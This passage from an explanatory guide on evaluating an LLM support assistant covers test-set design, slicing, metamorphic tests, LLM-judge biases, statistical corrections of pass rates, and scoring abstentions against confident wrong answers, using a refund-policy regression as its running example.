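People tend to change such rules while applying them. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners grade the output of a model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The researchers call this criteria drift, and they doubt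 that more time would have ended it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw.

Nine people grading a task that isn't their own may let their standards drift more than a support manager would when grading answers about refunds. But drift can hide a regression, because if graders relax a rule when the system keeps breaking it, a worse version can earn the same score. The shop can guard against this by dating every rule and, whenever one changes, regrading answers from both the old and new versions of the system.

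A team can also find missing rules by comparing several attempts at the same task and looking for disagreements, as *RubricCraft* (2026) does. This wouldn't have helped with the refund window, because after the rebuild every attempt would have given it as 30 days.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the shop's test cases should come from live traffic, with names and order numbers removed, because customers phrase things in ways that staff wouldn't think of. If a question depends on earlier messages, the test case should include them.

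Past incidents supply more cases. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* tells the team that owned an incident to write a test for it, which then stays in the suite. Keeping old tests matters because fixing one failure can create others. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this pattern in teams that find problems only after release.

Experts can add cases that are rare but predictable. For example, a customer may order while the return window is 30 days, then ask about a return on day 20, after the policy has changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) also recommends "hard negatives", which closely resemble a familiar question but need a different answer. An assistant that can explain how to return a damaged item may give the same instructions to someone who has changed their mind.

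Some test questions should have no answer in the documents. In one of Commey's examples, a user asks whether a business plan includes single sign-on, and the only retrieved text lists shared workspaces and priority support. The assistant says yes when it should say it doesn't know. The shop can write questions like this, or remove a page from a test copy of the index and ask something that only that page answers. It has to recheck these questions as the help pages grow, since a new page may answer them.

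Each case needs a label for its origin. Cases from incidents are in the set because the assistant once got them wrong, so the team can't use them to estimate its overall accuracy. The team should report them separately, as a list of cases that should all pass.

### Why the total is not enough

The team then divides the cases into groups of similar cases, called slices, and scores each slice separately. Commey's sample plan for a support assistant has 40% order inquiries, 25% return requests, 20% product questions, 10% complaints and 5% off-topic messages. Ma and colleagues suggest also covering different language styles and levels of complexity.

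An experiment by Commey shows what a total can hide. It tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering from supplied documents, and following instructions. Commey then tried several prompt changes of the kind that developers expect to help everywhere, including a set of generic rules appended to the user's prompt and a fuller system prompt. Qwen passed the following numbers of cases:

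| Task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Fuller system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data | 4 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Answering from documents | 26 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Following instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Total | 50 of 90 | 48 of 90 | 65 of 90 |

With the generic rules, the total fell by only two cases, although Qwen lost at least 17 of the 26 document questions it had been passing. The fuller system prompt looks like a clear success on the total, but a team that released it on that basis would have made its document answers worse. The results also differed between models, as the same generic rules raised Llama's score on document questions from 19 to 22.

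The size of these effects may not carry over to other applications. Commey wrote the prompts, the tests and the checks, and ran each case once. Commey wrote only 15 of the document questions by hand and generated the rest from templates. A document answer could also fail for lacking a citation marker, so the drop from 26 to 9 doesn't mean that 17 more answers were false. Larger models may be less sensitive, but Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, which suggests that they can still be affected.

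Larger models can also score higher overall while getting worse on particular slices. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, before and after four changes. The paper grouped the issues into slices of 5 to 19, based on how the agent had worked on them and whether it had solved them.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices that got worse |
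|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet replaced by Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt edit | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt edit | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The last column probably overstates the damage. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one more failure in a slice of five was enough. Some slices might well have "got worse" even if the researchers had just rerun the old version.

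CASPER is designed mainly to save time by ranking slices so that those most likely to have got worse are tested first. To rank them, it runs one to four cases from each slice on the new version and checks whether they still pass and whether the agent works differently, for instance by spending less of its time on testing. The researchers measured how quickly the ranking turned up damaged slices in lists where half the slices were damaged. On that measure, CASPER beat a random order by 8–34% with one case per slice and by 37–46% with four.

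However, four cases from each of 52 slices make 208 runs, a large part of a 500-case set. CASPER also has to learn from earlier changes whose effects the team knows, and the researchers tried it only on coding. It could be useful for an agent that works for a long time on each case. The shop doesn't need it, because grading all 500 answers would cost about $40 at the price Hasan and colleagues cite. Grouping by behaviour also wouldn't give the shop a slice called "refunds", which a support manager would find much easier to act on.

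### Matching traffic or adding rare, costly cases

If the shop draws 500 cases in the same proportions as its traffic, about 17 of them will concern the refund window. The overall score then estimates the accuracy that customers experience, and the rebuild would lower it from 90% to 87%. Seventeen questions are enough to reveal a complete collapse in that slice, but they are much less useful for detecting a milder fault. If accuracy on refund questions fell from 90% to 80%, the slice would lose fewer than two correct answers, which could easily be chance.

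The alternative is to include more of the cases where errors are expensive. If the shop used 100 refund-window questions and 400 others, the same mild fault would make about ten answers wrong. But the raw score would no longer reflect accuracy on the shop's actual traffic. After the rebuild, the assistant would get none of the 100 refund questions right and 360 of the others, scoring 72% when its real accuracy is 87%.

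To correct this, the team multiplies each slice's accuracy a(s) by that slice's share of real traffic w(s) and adds up the results:

accuracy = Σ w(s) × a(s)

For the shop after the rebuild, that gives 1/30 × 0% + 29/30 × 90% = 87%. The corrected figure is slightly less precise than one from a set that mirrors traffic, because 400 cases, rather than 483, now represent 97% of the questions. The team also has to update the shares when traffic changes, as it does before Christmas. The cases within each slice still have to be typical of what customers ask. If the shop fills the refund slice with the hardest questions its experts can think of, no weighting will produce an estimate of real accuracy.

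Weighting by traffic share treats every wrong answer as equally bad. The shop can also weight errors by what they cost. Suppose a wrong answer about the refund window costs $20 in disputes and goodwill, and any other wrong answer costs $1. Before the rebuild, errors cost about $3,270 a day. Afterwards they cost about $15,270, nearly five times as much, although accuracy fell by only three points. The dollar figures are guesses, as they would be in most companies, but even a rough guess would show that the refund-window slice needs more test cases. It makes sense to report both accuracy and error cost, along with the score for each slice.

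### Tests that need no known answer

Writing and maintaining right answers takes time, so it helps that some tests work without them. A team can reword a question and require the same answer, or change one fact and require a different one. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It checks whether several outputs fit together, which lets a team generate large numbers of tests without checking each answer by hand, as *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to 1998 and writes the general rule as

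R(i) ⇒ R(o)

If the inputs satisfy the relation R(i), the outputs must satisfy the relation R(o). For example, "Can I return boots after three weeks?" and "I've had these boots for 21 days, is it too late to send them back?" mean the same thing, so the assistant should allow the return in both replies or in neither.

Such tests can miss the shop's fault. After the rebuild, the assistant would tell both customers that they can return the boots, and the rewording test would pass because the two wrong answers agree. Changing a fact works better, but only if the team picks the right fact. Under the 14-day policy, a customer on day 10 and one on day 20 should get different answers. After the rebuild, both would be told yes, so the test would correctly fail. Customers on day 10 and day 40 would get different answers under either policy, so a test using that pair would miss the fault. To choose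 a useful pair, somebody has to know roughly where the limit is.

The team can avoid even that by changing the document. On a test copy of the site, it edits the new policy page to say 21 days, rebuilds the index with the usual import script, and asks about the refund window again. The answer should change, but with the faulty script it wouldn't, because the script drops the page. The test would expose the problem without a stored answer.

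*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) collected 191 relations of this kind and applied 36 of them to three language models in about 560,000 tests. According to Terragni, whose group did the work, 18% of the tests failed on average, and up to 80% failed for individual relations. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, which can happen, for instance, when rewording accidentally changes the meaning or when two different answers are both acceptable. If the checked failures were typical, roughly 11% of all the tests found a real fault.

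More than a third of failures are false alarms, so a single failure proves little. Terragni therefore recommends choosing five to ten relations that suit the application, running them after each change, and tracking the failure rate. If the test questions stay the same, badly reworded ones will tend to cause false alarms both before and after the change. A rise in the failure rate from 18% to 25% would then be worth investigating, even if nobody knows which failures are real.

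### Setting aside cases that nobody tunes against

Whenever the shop's engineers read the failed cases and adjust the prompt to fix them, they fit the assistant a little more closely to those particular questions. Adding a line such as "boots count as footwear" may fix one case and raise the score while helping almost no customers.

This can happen even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose the engineers try 20 prompts that are all equally good, each answering 90% of questions correctly and making its own random mistakes. On 500 questions, chance alone spreads the scores by

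√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

around 90%. The best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average. On the next 500 questions it will fall back to about 90%, and the team may think it has a regression when it never had an improvement. Real prompts tend to fail on many of the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller than this, but it grows with the number of versions a team tries.

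The usual remedy is to hold back part of the set. The shop might set aside 150 of its 500 cases, which nobody reads or tunes against, and score them only before a release. If the score on the other 350 keeps rising while the held-back score stays flat, the engineers have been tuning to those 350 cases. Reworded copies of a question have to stay on the same side of the split, or the held-back cases will repeat what the engineers have already seen.

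This works less well for small slices. If the 150 held-back cases are sampled in proportion to traffic, only about five concern the refund window, so the team can check the total score for overfitting but can hardly check that slice. A team that revises its prompt whenever the held-back score is disappointing is also tuning against those cases, only more slowly, so it needs to replace them with fresh conversations from time to time.

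Another risk of public benchmarks, Commey points out, is that their questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. A shop's own customer conversations are much less likely to have been in that data.

### Running the set and keeping it current

Zhou proposes a frozen test suite for regulated software such as clinical research systems, made up of the most important cases and failures the team has seen before. The team reruns the suite whenever it changes the model, the prompt templates or the ranking of search results, or makes major updates to the documents. The team then compares the new outputs with earlier ones, ignoring differences in wording and looking for broken requirements, such as a new factual error or a weaker refusal. A change of supplier might require the full suite, while a small prompt edit might require only part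 of it. Zhou gives no measurements of how many faults this catches.

The shop's fault would not have set off those triggers, because the index rebuild was routine. In Anthropic's guide to continuous evaluation, the suite runs on a schedule as well as after changes to the agent's configuration. A nightly run timed to follow the rebuild would have found the wrong refund answers by morning.

It would have found them only if the reference answers were up to date. A set of 500 cases written before the shop cut its refund window would have scored the assistant at about 87% while it was correctly saying 14 days. The score would have risen to about 90% when the rebuild brought back the old answer, so the team would have seen the regression as an improvement.

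To prevent this, each case can name the page its answer comes from, so that an edit to the page flags the case for review, though somebody still has to do the review. The shop could also have noticed the problem from its test scores, since the score on the refund slice must have dropped to nearly zero on the day the new page went live. A sudden drop right after a policy change often means that the reference answers need correcting.

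Test sets can also become too easy. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* separates regression tests, which a system should nearly always pass, from capability tests, which leave plenty of room for improvement. A set with a 99% pass rate works well for detecting that something has broken. But if only five of 500 cases fail, the set can't show that one version is much better than another, and a slightly weakened model may still get every easy question right. The shop also needs harder cases, such as questions that combine a sale item, a gift and a late delivery.

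The test set can still miss failures that nobody has thought of, as Anthropic's first tests missed the harm from Claude Code's word limit. More varied cases help, and so does going back to real conversations. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reading at least 100 new conversations in each review, typically every two to four weeks, and another 10–20 a week in between, chosen for oddities such as extreme length or repeated retries. The weekly sample should also include some ordinary conversations, because a customer who gets a confident but false refund date and leaves satisfied shows neither of those signs.

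## Grading the answers

The test set records what counts as a right answer, and a grader checks each reply against that standard. The grader can be a rule in code, a language model or a person. Cheap graders can run on every change, but they often check something narrower than whether an answer is true. A team should use the cheapest grader that can tell the right answer from the wrong ones the team expects.

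### Rules, references, sources and people

Rules cost almost nothing to run and always produce the same result for the same text. They work well for answers with a fixed form, such as an order number or a yes or no. To get a fixed form, the shop could have the assistant fill in a hidden field, "return window in days", which a rule can compare with 14. The field might not match the text the customer reads, so someone would have to compare the two occasionally.

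When wording varies, a program can compare the reply with a reference answer by meaning. Ma and colleagues describe a method that uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and then measures how similar the lists are. The threshold for a match is hard to set, and the method can miss factual errors. If a shop's reference answer is "You can return items within 14 days", the false reply "You can return items within 30 days" would probably score higher than the true reply "Sorry, your 14 days ended last Tuesday". Similarity works better for finding off-topic replies.

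A claim check splits a reply into claims and looks for support for each one in a source. "You have 30 days, and return postage is free" contains two claims, and the check can pass one and fail the other. If the source is the page the assistant retrieved, the 30-day claim passes because the old page supports it. That check shows only whether the reply matches the retrieved page. To test whether the claim is true, the shop has to check it against the policy its staff apply.

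A judge model is a language model that grades replies according to written instructions. It can grade replies however they are worded and apply criteria that no rule could express. Grading the shop's 500 test answers this way would cost about $40.

A person who takes a minute per answer and earns $25 an hour would cost about $210 for the same job. Careful grading can take much longer. For *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues paid annotators at that rate to compare pairs of answers on five criteria and write reasons, and each pair took 12 minutes on average. People also disagree with each other on some answers. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 94.5% of pass-or-fail criteria for exam answers in *BLUEX v2* (2026), and two raters agreed on 95.7% of answers in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). People's standards can also shift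 as they work. But a team still has to check its other graders against a person who knows the policy, and that person is also the best grader for kinds of failure that nobody has described yet.

### Setting up a judge model

The grading instructions should state the standard, as in "Fail the reply if it gives a return window other than 14 days." A question like "Is this a good answer?" leaves the standard undefined.

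*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference answer tend to pass too many wrong answers. Judges given only a reference answer can mark correct answers wrong if the reference leaves them out. Giving the judge the whole current policy, rather than only a one-sentence reference answer, helps with cases such as sale items.

A judge can also disregard its reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade replies strictly against those references. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected replies that matched the altered reference. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every set. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that newer models such as GPT-5.2 may not remove the risk,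 but its evidence on GPT-5.2 comes from a different task, so the direct test of GPT-5 seems the better guide. A private refund rule doesn't contradict a well-known fact, but a judge might still favor 30 days because it is a common return window. The shop can check for this by having the judge grade a few replies with each number.

The judge can return a pass or fail, or a score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested a metric that gives a reply 0, 2 or 4 points for no, partial or exact agreement with a reference. The metric makes the comparison twice, with the two texts in different orders, and averages the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores suit qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. They can mislead for facts, because an average of 0.9 doesn't show how many customers got a false date. Pass or fail grades show that number and make the judge's mistakes easier to count.

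A judge can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This can reveal small differences between a new version and the old one, but the better answer may still be false. For the refund window, the shop should grade each answer separately and then count the negative flips.

Many teams also ask the judge to explain its verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and found that asking for reasons did not consistently bring verdicts closer to human ones. The judges often gave reasons supporting verdicts that people disagreed with, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a grade is right.

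### How accurate current judges are

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts that in 2023, strong LLM judges agreed with human preferences in general chat a little over 80% of the time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that how much judges have improved depends on the task. On JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, GPT-4o from 2024 chose correctly 67% of the time, GPT-5.4 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 96%. On a benchmark of human preferences, all 21 judges scored between 79% and 85%.

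Preferences are harder to predict partly because people differ in taste. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. Checking a refund date is much more like JudgeBench, so the shop can hope for the higher figures but can't assume them. Norman and colleagues ranked one Llama model fifth on human preferences and twentieth on JudgeBench, which shows how poorly a published ranking can predict performance on a different task.

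Judges also make several systematic errors:

- **Length.** In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although winners were only 13–14 words longer on average. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict. A longer answer may also be more complete, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested 50 pairs in which the longer version added words but no new facts. A Llama model was among the judges that preferred the padded version, while Claude slightly preferred the original. In PRIMEAPE, ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

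- **Position.** If a judge sees every pair in both orders, the answer shown first should win half the time. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge was from that half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The Qwen model was also highly consistent when it graded the same pairs again, so repeating a test doesn't reveal this fault. Swapping the order does, and grading each answer separately avoids it.

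- **Its own style.** Mikhailov and colleagues paired judges with answers from their own model families, and in nine of twelve pairings the judge favoured the related answers. The size of the effect depends on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a GPT model called Terra gave its own medical answers lower scores than other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A good model may deserve a high rank, which is why *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores with trusted grades of the same answers. The shop should be careful when it moves its assistant to a model from the judge's family, because the score may rise for that reason alone.

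- **Questions it cannot answer.** Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models, because it could not reward a right answer to a question it got wrong. An accurate reference removes most of this problem if the judge follows it.

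### Checking a judge against people

To measure a judge, a team draws a random sample of answers and has people grade them without seeing the judge's verdicts. It then counts the four possible combinations. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) did this for answers to legal questions that a judge had graded against official answers:

| | People said right | People said wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge said right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
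| Judge said wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of right answers it passes, here 61.2 out of 72.0, or 85%. Its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it fails, here 27.1 out of 28.0, or 97%. This judge was too strict, often because it failed answers that were correct but vague. The judge in BLUEX v2, by contrast, mostly erred by passing answers that people had failed.

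A single agreement figure hides the difference. Since 90% of the shop's answers are right, a judge that passed everything would agree with people 90% of the time while catching no errors. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that passes everything has a κ of 0, but a judge with a respectable κ can still miss a large share of the errors. Suppose the shop's judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It agrees with people on 92.5% of answers and has a κ of 0.61, which researchers conventionally call "substantial".

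Even when judge models agree well with human raters, comparing their raw scores can mislead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) used six judge models to score 860 student essays on four topics, then averaged their scores. The averaged scores agreed well with human raters (κ = 0.66), but they were 0.17 points lower for one topic than for another on a five-point scale. A standard test found this gap statistically significant, although the human scores showed no significant difference between topics. The judges had overrated essays on some topics and underrated essays on others.

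As with the test cases, Arawjo advises setting aside some answers to measure the judge and using others to improve its instructions. The sample also needs enough wrong answers. If the shop labels 200 random answers, only about 20 will be wrong, so a specificity estimate of 70% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once a team knows how often its judge errs, it can work back from the judge's pass rate to the true one. The judge passes some right answers and some wrong ones, so

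observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is well known in medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty from both the test answers and the human-labelled sample.

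The shop's judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%. Before the rebuild, when 90% of answers are right, it passes

0.95 × 90% + 0.30 × 10% = 88.5%

If it handles the new errors like the old ones, after the rebuild it passes

0.95 × 87% + 0.30 × 13% ≈ 86.6%

Accuracy really drops by three points, but the pass rate the judge reports drops by only about two. Both reported pass rates are close to the true ones because the judge's lenient and strict mistakes happen to nearly cancel at this level of accuracy, which makes the judge look better than it is. Any change in the reported pass rate is still only 0.95 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.65 times the true change. Applying the formula to the unrounded pass rates recovers the true values of 90% and 87%.

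The correction also magnifies chance errors, because it divides by 0.65. If the shop labels 200 random answers and the judge grades an unlimited number, the corrected accuracy would typically be off by about 2.7 percentage points. If the shop just averaged the 200 human grades, the typical error would be 2.1 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a general rule for when the judge helps. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met it, though even the small GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

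The shop may still want the correction because it can reuse the same 200 labels for many later test runs. Reusing them saves work only if the judge's error rates stay the same from one version to the next, and they may not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

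This judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the example is extreme. Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each system, and making weaker claims when the figure is low or differs a lot between systems. In the shop, that means labelling some answers from both the old and the new version.

### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, estimates accuracy from the judge's verdicts on many answers, using a few human labels to correct the verdicts' average error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites a growing number of studies that apply it to AI evaluation. Suppose the judge passes 88.5% of 2,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, it passes 177 and a person passes 180. The judge's pass rate is therefore 1.5 points too low, and the corrected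 accuracy is 90%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is more precise than the correction from sensitivity and specificity when samples are large. A refinement gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. But the labels have to come from the version being measured. If the shop added the old 1.5 points to the 86.6% it saw after the rebuild, it would get about 88%, when the true figure is 87%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that the correction from sensitivity and specificity doesn't have this problem as long as those two rates hold steady.

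Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / total answers))

Here ρ² is the square of the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. For the shop's judge it is about 0.37, so 200 labels and 2,000 verdicts are worth about 300 labels. At the price Hasan and colleagues cite, those verdicts cost about $158, while a person could grade another 100 answers in under two hours. The method makes more sense when verdicts are cheap, when a person needs much longer than a minute to grade an answer, or when the judge is better. If the judge failed 95% of wrong answers instead of 70%, the same labels and verdicts would be worth about 440 labels.

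Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Each version needs at least 30 human labels, drawn at random, and the same questions should get labels in both versions. The correction can help even if nobody knows what is wrong with the judge. In a constructed example, a new prompt shortened an interview coach's feedback and improved it by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge's scores favoured longer feedback and showed no improvement. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points.

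### When the judge shares the assistant's error

All these corrections need human labels that reflect how the judge behaves now. Suppose the shop's judge looks up the refund policy in the same index as the assistant. Before the rebuild, both retrieve the 14-day page, and afterwards both retrieve the old one. All 667 refund-window answers a day are now wrong, and the judge passes them all because they match the old page.

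Nothing has changed on the other questions, where the judge passes 95% of the 17,400 right answers and 30% of the 1,933 wrong ones, or about 17,110 answers. It also passes all 667 false refund answers, bringing the total to about 17,777 out of 20,000.

| | True accuracy | Judge's pass rate | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rebuild | 90% | 88.5% | 90% |
| After, if the judge errs as before | 87% | 86.6% | 87% |
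| After, if the judge reads the old policy | 87% | 88.9% | 90.6% |

In the last row, the regression looks like a small improvement, and the correction makes that improvement look larger. The correction formula uses a 30% pass rate for wrong answers, but the judge now passes 48% of them overall and 100% of those about the refund window. Fresh labels would correct the estimate. But in a new sample of 200 answers, about seven would concern the refund window, and anyone who knew the policy would immediately see that all seven were wrong.

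A better defence is to keep the judge's facts separate from the assistant's. The shop could give the judge a short file of its main rules, edited directly by the person responsible for the policy and never passed through the import script. It could also add a few replies with known grades to every run, including "You have 30 days to return your boots". If the judge passes that reply, the team knows not to trust its other verdicts on refunds.

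Adding more judges doesn't help if they all read the same page. It also helps less than one might expect when the errors come from the models themselves. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The study estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth from the average correlation r between the errors of its n members:

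effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than one judge alone. The researchers also tried a panel of six leading models, including these three, whose vote was right 90.0% of the time. Adding five weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent and raised its accuracy to 91.5%, still below that of the three judges alone.

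*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found shared errors. All nine judges on its panel were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge also tended to make the same mistakes. So agreement among judges can't replace a sample graded by people.

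### Changing the judge

Changing the judge can create an apparent regression when the assistant has not changed. Suppose the shop replaces its lenient judge with one as strict as the judge in *Beyond Case Law*, which passed 85% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. The pass rate falls from 88.5% to 76.8%, although 90% of the answers are still right. The opposite change can hide a real regression. If the shop switched from the strict judge to the lenient one on the night of the rebuild, the pass rate would rise from 76.8% to 86.6% while accuracy fell by three points.

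The same thing can happen when somebody rewords the judge's instructions or the supplier updates its model. The shop should therefore save the assistant's answers as well as their grades. When it changes the judge, it can have the new one grade both the old and the new answers, so every comparison uses a single judge.

Airbnb has built its evaluation system around this problem. Saberidokht writes in *From weeks to a day* that the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real differences engineers look for are often only 1–3%. Airbnb also uses models to write reference answers, and about three-quarters of those changed when the company regenerated them. In that setting, a rise in score from 0.812 to 0.819 could come from the application, the judge or the references.

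Airbnb now stores each reference answer and each verdict. It files a verdict under the test case, the application's output, the judge's configuration and the version of the metric, and reuses it when all four match. More than half of the outputs from competing versions were identical, so reusing verdicts saves money as well as removing noise. Engineers also repeat comparisons with other judges. Saberidokht writes that a difference that "flips under judge swap" isn't worth shipping.

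The account gives no figures on how many bad releases this prevented. Rotating judges exposes errors peculiar to one of them, but would not expose errors they all share. Storing verdicts makes them repeatable, so wrong verdicts are repeated too. If the shop copied the system, it would also have to store the refund policy version with each verdict. Otherwise, a "pass" the judge gave to "30 days" when that was the rule would still count after the window changed to 14 days.

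## Measuring and blocking confident wrong answers

A pass-or-fail grade can treat an admission of doubt the same as a false answer. If the shop's assistant tells a customer "I'm not sure, let me pass you to a colleague", a strict judge fails the reply, just as it fails the false reply "You have 30 days". The first customer waits a few minutes, but the second may send back boots that the shop will refuse. The second reply is a confident wrong answer, which means it is false and shows no sign of doubt, so the customer has no reason to check it. To count such answers, a team has to separately score abstentions, which are replies where the application admits that it doesn't know or passes the question to a person. The team can also test replies before customers see them and replace the doubtful ones with abstentions.

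### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces plausible falsehoods in a model's output, usually called "hallucinations", to both stages of the model's training.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

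Their proof compares producing true statements with the easier job of telling true statements from false ones. Take an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and use the language model to sort them by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their share of the training text. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V| / |E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large because it imitates the text badly. False answers are therefore not inevitable, and the second stage of training could teach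 a model to abstain.

Most tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave none for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests are rewarding guesses. Letting a model search documents reduces false answers, but this scoring still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

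This argument shows that an incentive exists, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it. Current models differ widely in how often they guess, so developers must have some choice. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, notes that guessing can be useful in work such as coding, where a developer can run the result and throw it away if it fails. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, because a reply can express doubt without refusing to answer, and some errors are worse than others. Some confident errors also aren't guesses, as when the shop's assistant copies "30 days" from a real page after the index rebuild.

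### Scoring that counts abstentions

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −3 for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is above 75%. For any other threshold t, the matching penalty is t / (1 − t), so a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions. (They pair 75% with a penalty of 2, but their own formula gives 3.)

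The table applies this rule to three versions of the shop's assistant, each answering 20,000 questions a day. The first is the current one, before the rebuild. The second passes some doubtful questions to staff. The third is the second version after it switches to a new model that never abstains.

| Version | Right | Passed to staff | Wrong | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 18,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 90% | 12,000 |
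| Cautious | 18,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 90% | 16,200 |
| Cautious, with the new model | 18,400 | 0 | 1,600 | 92% | 13,600 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the first two versions, although one gives more than three times as many wrong answers as the other. The new model replaced 1,400 abstentions with 400 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. This raised its accuracy, so a team that tracked only accuracy would release it.

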